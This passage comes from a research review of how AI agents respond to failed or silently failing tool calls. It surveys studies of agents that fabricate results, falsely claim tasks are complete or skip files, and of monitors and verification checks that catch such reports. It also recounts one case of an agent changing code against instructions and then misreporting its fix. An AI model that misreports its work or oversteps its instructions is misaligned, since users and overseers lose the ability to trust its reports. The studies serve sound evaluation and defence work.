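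Other training without deliberate faults had mixed results. The MUA-RL recipe trains agents in longer conversations with simulated users. After an error, its agents scored higher than the corresponding Qwen3 models at 8 billion parameters (44.9% vs. 38.0%) and 32 billion (46.6% vs. 37.7%), but lower at 14 billion (42.6% vs. 49.8%). Training without noise also raised the scores of LongCat and both Qwen3 agents in noisy tests. Those agents worked in multi-turn environments, where they could probably learn something about recovering from their own mistaken calls.

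Training without noise sometimes makes an agent lose a larger share of its ordinary score when faults appear, but not always. The Qwen3-8B agent kept 77% of its score both before and after training without noise, and 86% after training with it. On VitaBench, LongCat kept 63% before training, 47% after training without noise and 70% after training with it. On τ²-Bench, it kept 75%, 71% and 76%, respectively.

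### Altered prompts improved recovery from errors

Zhou and colleagues then changed the training data with a recipe called ToolRL-DR, which keeps the ToolRL method and Qwen2.5-3B but alters the examples in 16 ways. It adds typing errors to requests, rewrites tool descriptions, inserts duplicate tools with the wrong arguments, and gives tools misleading names or misleading claims about cost and speed. "DR" stands for domain randomization, a robotics method in which developers vary a simulator's conditions so that the robot is less likely to meet unfamiliar ones in the real world. None of the 3,905 training examples included a failed call.

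The altered examples still improved accuracy after an error. Both models scored about 64% with working tools. When the first call failed, the standard ToolRL model lost 31.5 percentage points, while the ToolRL-DR model lost 23.1, a loss about 27% smaller. The difference was statistically significant.

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-3B lost 23.7 points, almost the same as the ToolRL-DR model. So ToolRL-DR hardly changed the gap relative to the original model, and we could equally say that it avoided the extra fragility that standard ToolRL training introduced. It did improve absolute accuracy after an error, from 37.1% in the original model to 41.2%. A version with only half the examples altered lost 23.2 points, so doubling the share of altered examples made no difference to this kind of fault. The comparison uses one trained model of each kind, and the standard one is a public release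 by ToolRL's developers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence. They sorted what the models did in the 1,194 error cases (199 tasks with six errors each), which gives approximately these counts:

| What the model did after the error | Standard ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Made the correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Wrote text without making a call | 380 | 240 |

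The standard model chose the wrong call or no call in 72 of the 199 tasks even when nothing failed. Across six errors, those tasks would produce 432 failures even if the model had no problem recovering. The clearest change is therefore in the last row, where the ToolRL-DR model stopped without making another call much less often.

The model may have learned a simpler rule, "always make a call", rather than how to read errors. That rule would also produce more retries after an error. Confusing examples can lead a model to explain instead of calling a tool. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which a reworded tool description led the standard model to decide that no tool was suitable. ToolRL's grader rewards correct calls and gives no credit for the content of an explanation, so training on many such examples could teach the model to always make a call. The increase in wrong calls is consistent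 with that rule but doesn't prove it.

An agent would probably recover from failed tool calls better if it had practiced with real errors than if it had only seen altered prompts. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison for misleading tool names and claims. Standard ToolRL was 18.8% accurate on those tasks. Training on other kinds of alteration raised accuracy to 23.0%, and including misleading names and claims in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. The prediction about failed calls assumes that they work the same way.

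### The model trained on clean data often admitted the failure

The 380 cases where the standard ToolRL model stopped are some evidence against the idea that clean training teaches agents to claim success. We would expect an agent that had learned to report success after every call to ignore the error and report a result. Zhou and colleagues say that this model often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and that the user should try again later. It had read the return value, even though no call ever failed during its training.

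However, the paper doesn't report how many of the 380 responses were honest. Their category includes any text without a valid tool call, so an invented answer would also count. The test doesn't separately score whether what the model tells the user is true.

In one published example, the standard ToolRL model invented a result and later acknowledged an error in the same conversation. A user asked for a bank balance, and the model wrote the correct call but added, before any tool had responded, that the balance was $1,000. The grader marked this output as correct because it checks only the call. When the software then returned a timeout, the model said there had been an issue retrieving the balance and asked the user for the access token again.

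This example suggests that call-based training has a narrower effect. The grader ignores text after the call, so nothing in the reward discourages the model from inventing a result there. But an explicit error message may still trigger an honest response that the model learned earlier, from ordinary text or other training. A silent failure provides no such message. We can't tell from one example how often either behavior occurs.

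The scoring also penalizes agents for honestly reporting a failure, even when that is the best response. One of the six errors means that the user's credentials are invalid or expired. Repeating the call is unlikely to help, so a sensible agent would tell the user, but that response scores zero. Another error means that the provider has received too many requests, and an immediate retry is questionable there too. Good judgment may partly explain why OpenAI's o4-mini made the correct call again in only 10% of credential cases and 7% of rate-limit cases, compared with 62% of timeout cases and 67% of unreadable-response cases.

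For the same reason, fewer text-only responses aren't always an improvement. After the credential error, the ToolRL-DR model repeated the correct call 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the standard model. The benchmark counts this as better recovery, but a user whose password has expired might prefer an agent that reports the problem.

Retries also help less when a tool stays broken. In another test of the standard ToolRL model, the timeout could recur up to three times, and the model recovered in 14.6% of tasks, down from 47.7% with a single timeout. An agent whose retries keep failing eventually needs to stop and report the failure accurately, but ToolRL's reward doesn't train it to do this.

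### OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes in some of GPT-5's training tasks, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. This raises *h*, the reward for an honest failure report in the break-even formula.

The incentive is different in the other training environments. Meituan and Chen et al. both kept every task solvable, so an agent earned its reward by finding a way around the fault. Meituan also prepared LongCat with worked examples of tool use that all reached the correct final state. Choosing only such examples leaves out honest reports of failure, as rejection sampling does in general.

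OpenAI tested what its models told users when the browsing tools were broken. GPT-5's deception rate was 0.11, compared with 0.61 for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Of the results compared here, only this one measures whether the agent's final report was true. The test covered cases where the agent could see that something was wrong, and it didn't measure how often the agent checked the outcome of an action that appeared to succeed.

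The difference is large, but we can't attribute it to the broken-tool training. Any other difference between GPT-5 and o3, such as their size or training data, could have affected how they report failures. GPT-5 might, for example, be better at recognizing that a page hasn't loaded. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train two versions of GPT-5 that differ only in whether they were trained with broken tools.

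Even such a pair would not show which part of the training mattered, because OpenAI combined broken tools with a reward for honesty. Broken tools alone could train the agent to deceive. If the browser fails and a grader rewards any answer that looks plausible, the agent earns more by inventing an answer than by admitting that it found nothing. With an honesty reward but no broken tools, the agent would have few chances to earn that reward.

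The test also resembles the training, since both involve unavailable tools. GPT-5's low deception rate with broken browsers shows that it handles a situation close to one it practiced. That rate is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave after receiving a success message for an email that never left the queue.

o3 misled users in most of these tests, which shows that visible failures don't guarantee honest reports. The much smaller ToolRL model often said that its tool had failed, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. We also can't tell from o3's score whether it was trained with stubs, working services or something else.

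### None of these comparisons includes an always-succeeding stub

None of the studies above tests the stub hypothesis directly. A direct test would require training copies of one model, some with stubs that always succeed and some with tools that can fail, and then counting how often each copy checks the outcomes of its actions and how often it falsely claims to have completed a task.

Even the versions trained without faults did not receive a success message for every action, unlike an agent trained on a stubbed `send_email`. LongCat and the Qwen3 agents worked with stateful simulations. Meituan's data includes failed calls, though the company excludes them from the text that the model learns to imitate. The TravelPlanner agents used real searches of a local database, and the ToolRL models received no response to their calls.

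Silent failures are also rare in these experiments. All six errors in *AgentRobustBench* are visible, as is the error in the TravelPlanner study. Zhou and colleagues list tools that return success without changing anything as a problem for future versions of their benchmark. *Bench2Robust* does inject silent faults, such as incomplete or out-of-date data, but an agent couldn't fix these by resending an email.

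Chen and colleagues come closer, since some of their tools return incorrect information without an error. As they describe the method, though, the noise changes what a tool returns after it has run, not the tool's effect on the database. A tool therefore wouldn't report success for a return request that never reached the database. It could process the return and then give the agent an error. In that case a check would prevent a duplicate request, but the paper doesn't report whether agents made one.

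The closest available measure of how often the agent checked its work is the number of tool calls per task. In noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 13.9 calls before training, 13.7 after training without noise and 11.4 after training with noise. With working tools, the averages were closer together, at 7.1, 7.4 and 6.7. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as fewer redundant calls. If noise had taught the agent to confirm every action, we might expect the total to rise, although a larger fall in pointless retries could hide extra checks. The noise-trained agent also wrote about twice as much text as the original model, but the researchers didn't assess whether that text was accurate.

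## What do trained agents do when a tool fails or only appears to succeed?

Researchers can test a trained agent by planting a failure in one of its tools and comparing the agent's final answer with the truth. None of the tests below records whether the models had trained with stubs, stateful simulations or live services, so the results can't show where the agents learned their behavior.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the correct answer. The models often copied the wrong output and invented a justification for it. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of them. With step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. But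 these models could do much of the arithmetic themselves, while an agent that asks a database for last month's sales has much less to check the result against.

### Partial data produced the most false answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built RetryRealistic, a test in which agents work with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks takes several steps and has a backup route to the answer. The test makes one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on about half of retries, while the other six faults persist however often the agent repeats the call.

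Four agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a planted fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the known result. It graded an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable. Runs that ended without a result also counted as honest failures, which favors the agents.

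| Planted fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
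| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

With the partial-data fault, the tool returns only some of the data the agent requested and gives no error. In one run, an agent received half the rows it needed and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. It had added up those rows correctly, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for its answer, but a user would have no reason to doubt it. The 38.3% rate probably understates the problem, because the fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the query returned a single row.

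Agents fabricated about as often after a denied permission as after a timeout, even though they rarely found the answer once access was denied and so had many more chances to fabricate. Among runs that didn't end in a correct answer, agents fabricated in 63% of those with partial data and 16% of those with a denied permission.

Agents mostly accepted partial or malformed data when they first saw it. Such data appeared in 609 runs, and in 554 of them the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". Repeating the call would have returned the same data, so the agent needed a different kind of check, such as counting the rows in the original file.

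They also report that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% where they retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because the low-retry group includes the partial-data runs, in which no call visibly failed and fabrication was most common. When a tool denied access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

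A further experiment gives better evidence that the content of the tool's reply matters. In 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call return partial data, an empty result or a refusal. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal.

Overall fabrication rates also varied by model, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, although even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. The kind of fault explained about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variance came from other sources, such as the task.

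When the prompt made agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Reasoning seems to give agents a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered overall fabrication to 13.7%. But fabrication with partial data went from 38% to 40%, possibly because agents didn't notice the gaps they were supposed to report.

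### The monitor helped least when there was no error

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second, stronger model that watches the agent's work. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent corrections. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output, and recalculates simple totals, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The monitor then judges only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

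The code replaced an earlier design in which the monitor model judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of that design's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception: it fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

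With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never intervened in 224 of these 324 runs, because it intervenes only after an error and this fault doesn't produce one. The code couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows.

### Agents respond to error messages more than to wrong content

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separately measured whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 tasks in stateful environments, where a tool could time out, disappear, reject a renamed parameter or return a wrong value in the correct format. A model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

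Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may have been general suspicion. Agents detected the three kinds of explicit error at nearly the same rate, although the errors required different responses. An agent that noticed a wrong value but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

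Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. They detected 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. The warning in *Tools Fail* had worked much better, perhaps because those models were judging a single output while Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer plan.

Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families. Kaynar and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced fabrication in RetryRealistic. These results are compatible because Kraishan compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked. A reasoning model may also notice a fault without mentioning it in its visible message.

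When a tool gives an explicit error, failing to read the return value therefore seems to be the least common of the three habits behind "the agent assumed it worked". Agents much more often fail to question a return value that looks normal. We would expect this pattern if training had weakened outcome checks more than reading, but we would also expect it without any harmful training, because recognizing an error message is easier than working out that a plausible number is wrong.

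Most of these faults affected information that the agent was reading. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested something closer to a stubbed `send_email`. In some tasks, the tool reported success when the requested change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Three models did the same tasks with and without a second tool that checked the actual state. Having the check lowered the rate of wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points, although the benefit varied greatly between models. Without it, the agents had no way to find out whether the change had happened, much like an agent that places an order in MedAgentBench.

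### Some agents notice a problem and report a result anyway

An agent may also detect a fault and still pass on the faulty result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalog met two or three conditions. The catalog's server sometimes mishandled the request, for example by ignoring a condition, and returned a plausible but wrong count with a normal success code. They also found at least one such silent fault in 11 of 15 public research services, including counts up to 691 times too large.

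Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. Warning the agents that the result had failed a consistency check lowered the rate only to 70.1%, even though their stated confidence fell and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, but ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The rate fell to 1.7% when the software running the tools withheld the suspect number. The software didn't repair the counts, so most of that improvement came from agents declining to answer.

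*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied only what models tell the user after a tool call fails. Six models were given 100 requests, each with the record of a call that had already failed, such as a web page timing out, an attachment missing or a test program crashing. The models couldn't retry the call. Human graders marked 3,600 responses written under three kinds of instruction.

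| Instruction | False claim of success | Invented detail | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Report status, evidence, limitation and next action separately | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Four-fifths of the requests behind the 22.8% rate put some kind of pressure on the model, and the rest were neutral, so the rate doesn't mean that models ignore nearly a quarter of visible errors. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, the false-claim rate was 85.0% when the user forced a choice between answers, and it was also high when the user pressed the model to conceal the failure. It was near zero for neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that suggested an expected answer. Guessing because the user insists on an answer is different from writing "done"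 out of habit. The requests in each group also concerned different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pressure.

The separate fields in the last row probably help because the model has to name its evidence before the user sees a conclusion. However, that instruction changed both the wording and the format, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the two separately. They also included no successful tool calls, so we don't know whether the format would make models doubt correct results.

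### Requiring a measurement before the claim

In computer-aided design (CAD), a program can check exactly whether an agent did what it claims. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026) asked four models to write code for 13 mechanical parts, such as washers, brackets and stepped shafts. They counted a run as a silent failure when the code produced a valid solid and the agent claimed to be done, but the part failed at least one requirement.

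In the simplest condition, the agent wrote the code once and never saw the part. It claimed success in 153 of 156 attempts, 22 of which were silent failures. In another condition, the software ran the code and returned measurements of the part, including its dimensions and the position and depth of its holes, but didn't indicate whether they were correct. If the agent changed the code and claimed to be done in the same message, the software didn't accept the claim until the agent had seen measurements of the new version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156, and the share of completion claims that were correct rose from 64.1% to 96.0%.

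To isolate the effect of the rule about when agents can claim success, Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the test with the same measurements but let agents claim success for code they hadn't yet measured. The agents had 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the stricter rule. The difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.056), and one of the four models did slightly better under the looser rule. There is stronger evidence that the stricter rule made claims more accurate, since only 67.6% of claims were correct under the looser rule.

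One bracket had an ambiguous specification and accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across all conditions. With that bracket excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the improvement. The stricter procedure used about 13 times as many input tokens as a single attempt.

Even requiring an agent to measure its work doesn't guarantee that it will report the outcome accurately. One agent designed a part with a hole that should have been 30 mm deep but was only 15 mm. The measurements showed this, and the agent's final message noted that the hole was half the required depth but still ended with "DONE".

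### A check can pass when the work is wrong

The CAD agents had a program to measure their work, but agents usually have to design their own checks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks through a command line, and planted no faults. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state and ran the official tests on it to compare the result with the agent's own check.

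The ten agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, so outcome checks are not always rare. All ten used the same surrounding software, which may have encouraged checking. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. When a check revealed an error, the agent repaired it 49.4% of the time.

Replacing the illustrative chances of detection (0.9) and repair (0.6) in the break-even formula with these figures raises the break-even failure rate from 1.9% to 3.3%. Confirming that an email was sent is probably easier than testing a program, so this isn't an estimate for agents in general. But it shows that poor checks can make checking less worthwhile even when failures are fairly common.

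A small experiment in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on repairing live software, shows how a reasonable check can mislead. The researchers altered one task so that an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, and no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times. In 11 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test write had succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned.

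On the unaltered task, the same configuration made the repair and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. Fu and colleagues designed the altered task to test their grader, and they don't treat the 11 false reports as a measure of how agents generally behave. But these agents had run an outcome check and relied on its result. A second write a few seconds later would probably have failed.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, found a wider range of misleading checks on a live storage service. They asked seven models to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the file's size at that site every three seconds and counted the task as complete if the whole file appeared within 30 seconds. Of 56 runs without a planted fault, 23 missed the deadline, and the agents falsely reported 21 of those as complete. In 20 of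 these 21 runs, the agent had read something back from the service before making its report.

| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| The target site, which showed no file | 6 |
| The transfer job's status, which showed a successful submission | 5 |
| A transfer that did finish, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the parent folder, which included other data | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

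The late transfers are the least serious cases, because the agents' original instructions didn't mention the 30-second limit and the file eventually arrived. In the other cases, the file wasn't at its destination. (Elsewhere, the paper counts four late transfers instead of five.)

The service also accepted calls in which some models gave the target site's ordinary name instead of the required internal identifier. It showed no error but didn't copy the file. A real service can therefore behave much like a stub, although here the agent could have discovered the mistake by looking for the file at the target.

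### What makes a check adequate

A check has to examine the thing the user asked for, which in the storage study was the file at the named site. The transfer job's status only showed that the service had accepted the job, and other files could have made the folder's size greater than zero. Similarly, finding an email in the sent folder doesn't show that it was delivered, because it may still bounce.

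A check made too early can also mislead the agent, because it may fail when the action is about to succeed or pass when the effect won't last. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore proposes checks with three possible results: true, false and unknown. If a newly placed order isn't visible yet, an agent that gets "unknown" should look again, while one that gets "false" might place a duplicate. The check must only read the state, so that repeating it has no side effects.

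Agents often stopped too soon on the ordinary *Incident-Arena* tasks. They failed 1,948 of 3,000 trials across ten model configurations, and in 756 of those failures the agent declared the repair complete while the service was still performing outside its limits. Yet within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took at least five. Some agents that kept working undid a correct repair. It is better to leave the repair alone and test it under continued use.

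An adequate check must also be able to produce a different result if the action failed. Repeating a query to a server that ignores one of its conditions only returns the same wrong number. Dip and colleagues instead use a rule that any correct count must satisfy. For two conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalog has 120 liver samples, 30 of them from women. If the server ignores the donor's sex, it returns 120 for liver samples from women and another 120 for liver samples from everyone else. These add up to 240, which can't be right when there are only 120 liver samples in total. The check reveals the fault without anyone knowing the correct answer in advance.

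Sometimes the available tools can't show whether an action worked. Wang gives the example of a request that takes effect but whose confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never taken effect. Retrying is right if the request failed, but may duplicate the action if it succeeded, and the agent can't work out which happened by reasoning better. It needs a way to look up what happened, or a service that recognizes a repeated request and carries it out only once.

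Finally, the agent has to act on what the check shows. Six of the false reports in the storage study came after the agent had looked in the right place and seen no file. Orzechowski and colleagues also gave agents the exact target, the success condition and the deadline, and told them to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8 of 56 runs, mostly because agents no longer named the wrong site and less often forgot to start the transfer. But the agents still reported six of those eight runs as complete.

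The researchers then had a separate program, rather than the agent, decide whether the task was complete. The program withheld each completion report until it found the whole file at the target. Until then, it waited or sent the agent back to try again. Across 112 runs, half of them with a planted delay, the program accepted 109 completions, and later readings contradicted none of them. For the two models with itemized bills, the checks raised the cost of running the model by 5% to 17%.

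## How often do agents in use report actions they did not complete?

Researchers planted most of the failures in the tests above, so those results can't show how often agents make false completion claims in ordinary work. Measuring that rate requires runs where nobody broke a tool on purpose. Even in those runs, an agent can make a false claim in four ways, shown here for an agent that sends email.

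| Kind of false claim | Example | What contradicts the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored error | The mail service replies that the address doesn't exist, and the agent reports the email as sent | The return value |
| Silent failure | The service returns "success", but the message never leaves the queue | Only the state of the mail system |
| Missing action | The agent reports the email as sent but never called the service | The list of calls |
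| Partial work | The agent writes to nine of twelve customers and reports that it wrote to all of them | The list of calls, compared with the request |

An agent's transcript is enough to disprove a false claim of completion unless the failure was silent, so a study that compares reports with transcripts will tend to miss silent failures. Comparing reports with the final state of the system catches any false claim that left the system in the wrong state, but usually doesn't show which kind of false claim it was.

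Some incidents are hard to classify. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a GitHub complaint from a developer who had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the change, but it had not finished doing so. It also said that a command for listing changes showed none, when there were some. The claimed repair was partial work. The statement about the command was a misreported return value if the agent ran the command, and a missing action if it didn't.

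### Nearly half of failed airline and retail runs ended in a false claim

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-Bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark compares the company's records at the end of a run with those a correct solution would produce, and 1,730 runs failed.

Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, phrases such as "I'm unable to" marked an honest failure, and messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous. By this method, 36% of the failed runs were false successes, 44% honest failures and 21% ambiguous. Most runs succeeded, so false successes made up about 6% of all runs.

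The rates differed greatly between the three kinds of company.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the company's records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act, and can see whether the problem is gone. If the customer says the phone still has no signal, the agent learns that the problem remains without having to check. This would explain telecom's low rate, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of this type, produced just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in many ways.

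The method could also count some true statements as false successes. For example, an agent might grant a refund that the correct solution doesn't include, then truthfully tell the customer about it. The run would still fail, and word patterns can't show that the refund happened. But a human check of 200 failed runs supported 92% of the false-success labels, which suggests that such mistakes were uncommon.

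The share of failed runs that ended in a false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was 30–35% for the two Claude models and roughly 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning at length, but Advani found that in these runs it argued that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments, music and notes. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't need to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a declared status, agents declared success in 1,425 (75.8%). The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

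That percentage leaves out two groups of runs. In 3,120 runs, the agent stopped without declaring anything, and counting these as failures without a false claim would lower the rate. Advani also excluded two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever happened. That status isn't evidence of the model's judgment, but a user would still receive a false report every time such an agent finished a run without completing the task.

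In AppWorld, the features that best predicted a false success were repeated requests to read data, such as payment cards or liked songs, with no call that changed anything before the agent declared the task done. Failures that agents admitted more often contained repeated attempts to place an order. Many of the false successes therefore seem to be cases where the agent never took the required action. False successes made up 88% of failures with a declared status on easy tasks, compared with 70% on hard ones. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely declared success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

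### Language models are weak judges of success

Advani also asked five language models to judge whether τ²-Bench runs had succeeded. The best scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. On AppWorld, where the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54.

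The judges relied heavily on confident wording, rating runs that ended with a claim of completion as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the outcome. A simple classifier based on word statistics did much better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's alarms were false.

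Several of the figures below depend on labels from language models, so this result is a reason to treat them with caution. But the judges in Advani's test, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and a judge does better when it receives the relevant evidence along with the agent's report.

### In file reviews, agents often claimed to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied tasks that agents only partly complete. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review. In its five scenarios, the agent plans a software team's work from its backlog, vets mathematical proofs, audits a billing service for security, reviews a cloud configuration, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit within each model's context window, and all the tools work.

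Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. Eight of the models ran in their developers' own command-line products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the tools returned at least one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A language-model judge then received the list of touched and untouched files and classified what the agent had told the user.

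| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it either claims a complete review or fails to mention that the review was incomplete. Reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. Only explicit claims count as false completion claims here, and they appeared in 52.8% of incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs. The distinction matters most for Grok-4.6, which seldom claimed to have read everything but usually didn't mention what it had skipped. That omission is still a fault, because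 the user had asked each agent to explain how it scoped its review.

When a run was incomplete, agents made a false claim about as often here as in the airline and retail tasks. The share of all runs with a false claim was more than three times as high because incomplete runs were far more common. A model's rate of false claims per task therefore depends heavily on how often it leaves work unfinished. That rate could fall as the model finishes more tasks, even if it is no more honest about its failures than before.

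The false claims hid missed defects from users. Each scenario contained one to four planted defects. Agents that read something from every file missed 32% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Many agents can delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and send back a summary. Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. Requiring it increased the share of runs that touched every file, but among incomplete Claude runs it also increased the share of misleading reports. The GPT models' reports were nearly always misleading in both conditions. A subagent's summary is a kind of return value, and Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic, Opus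 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behavior. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. But the standard for reading a file was lenient, and a run that touched every file could not count as a false claim. Of those runs, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

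### Over a third of sampled coding reports contained an unfaithful claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real use through SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions whose developers chose to share their logs. They randomly selected 500 sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 that described work on a task. They then compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it.

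Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The rate per claim is lower. They also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from the reports, and its reported precision and recall imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.
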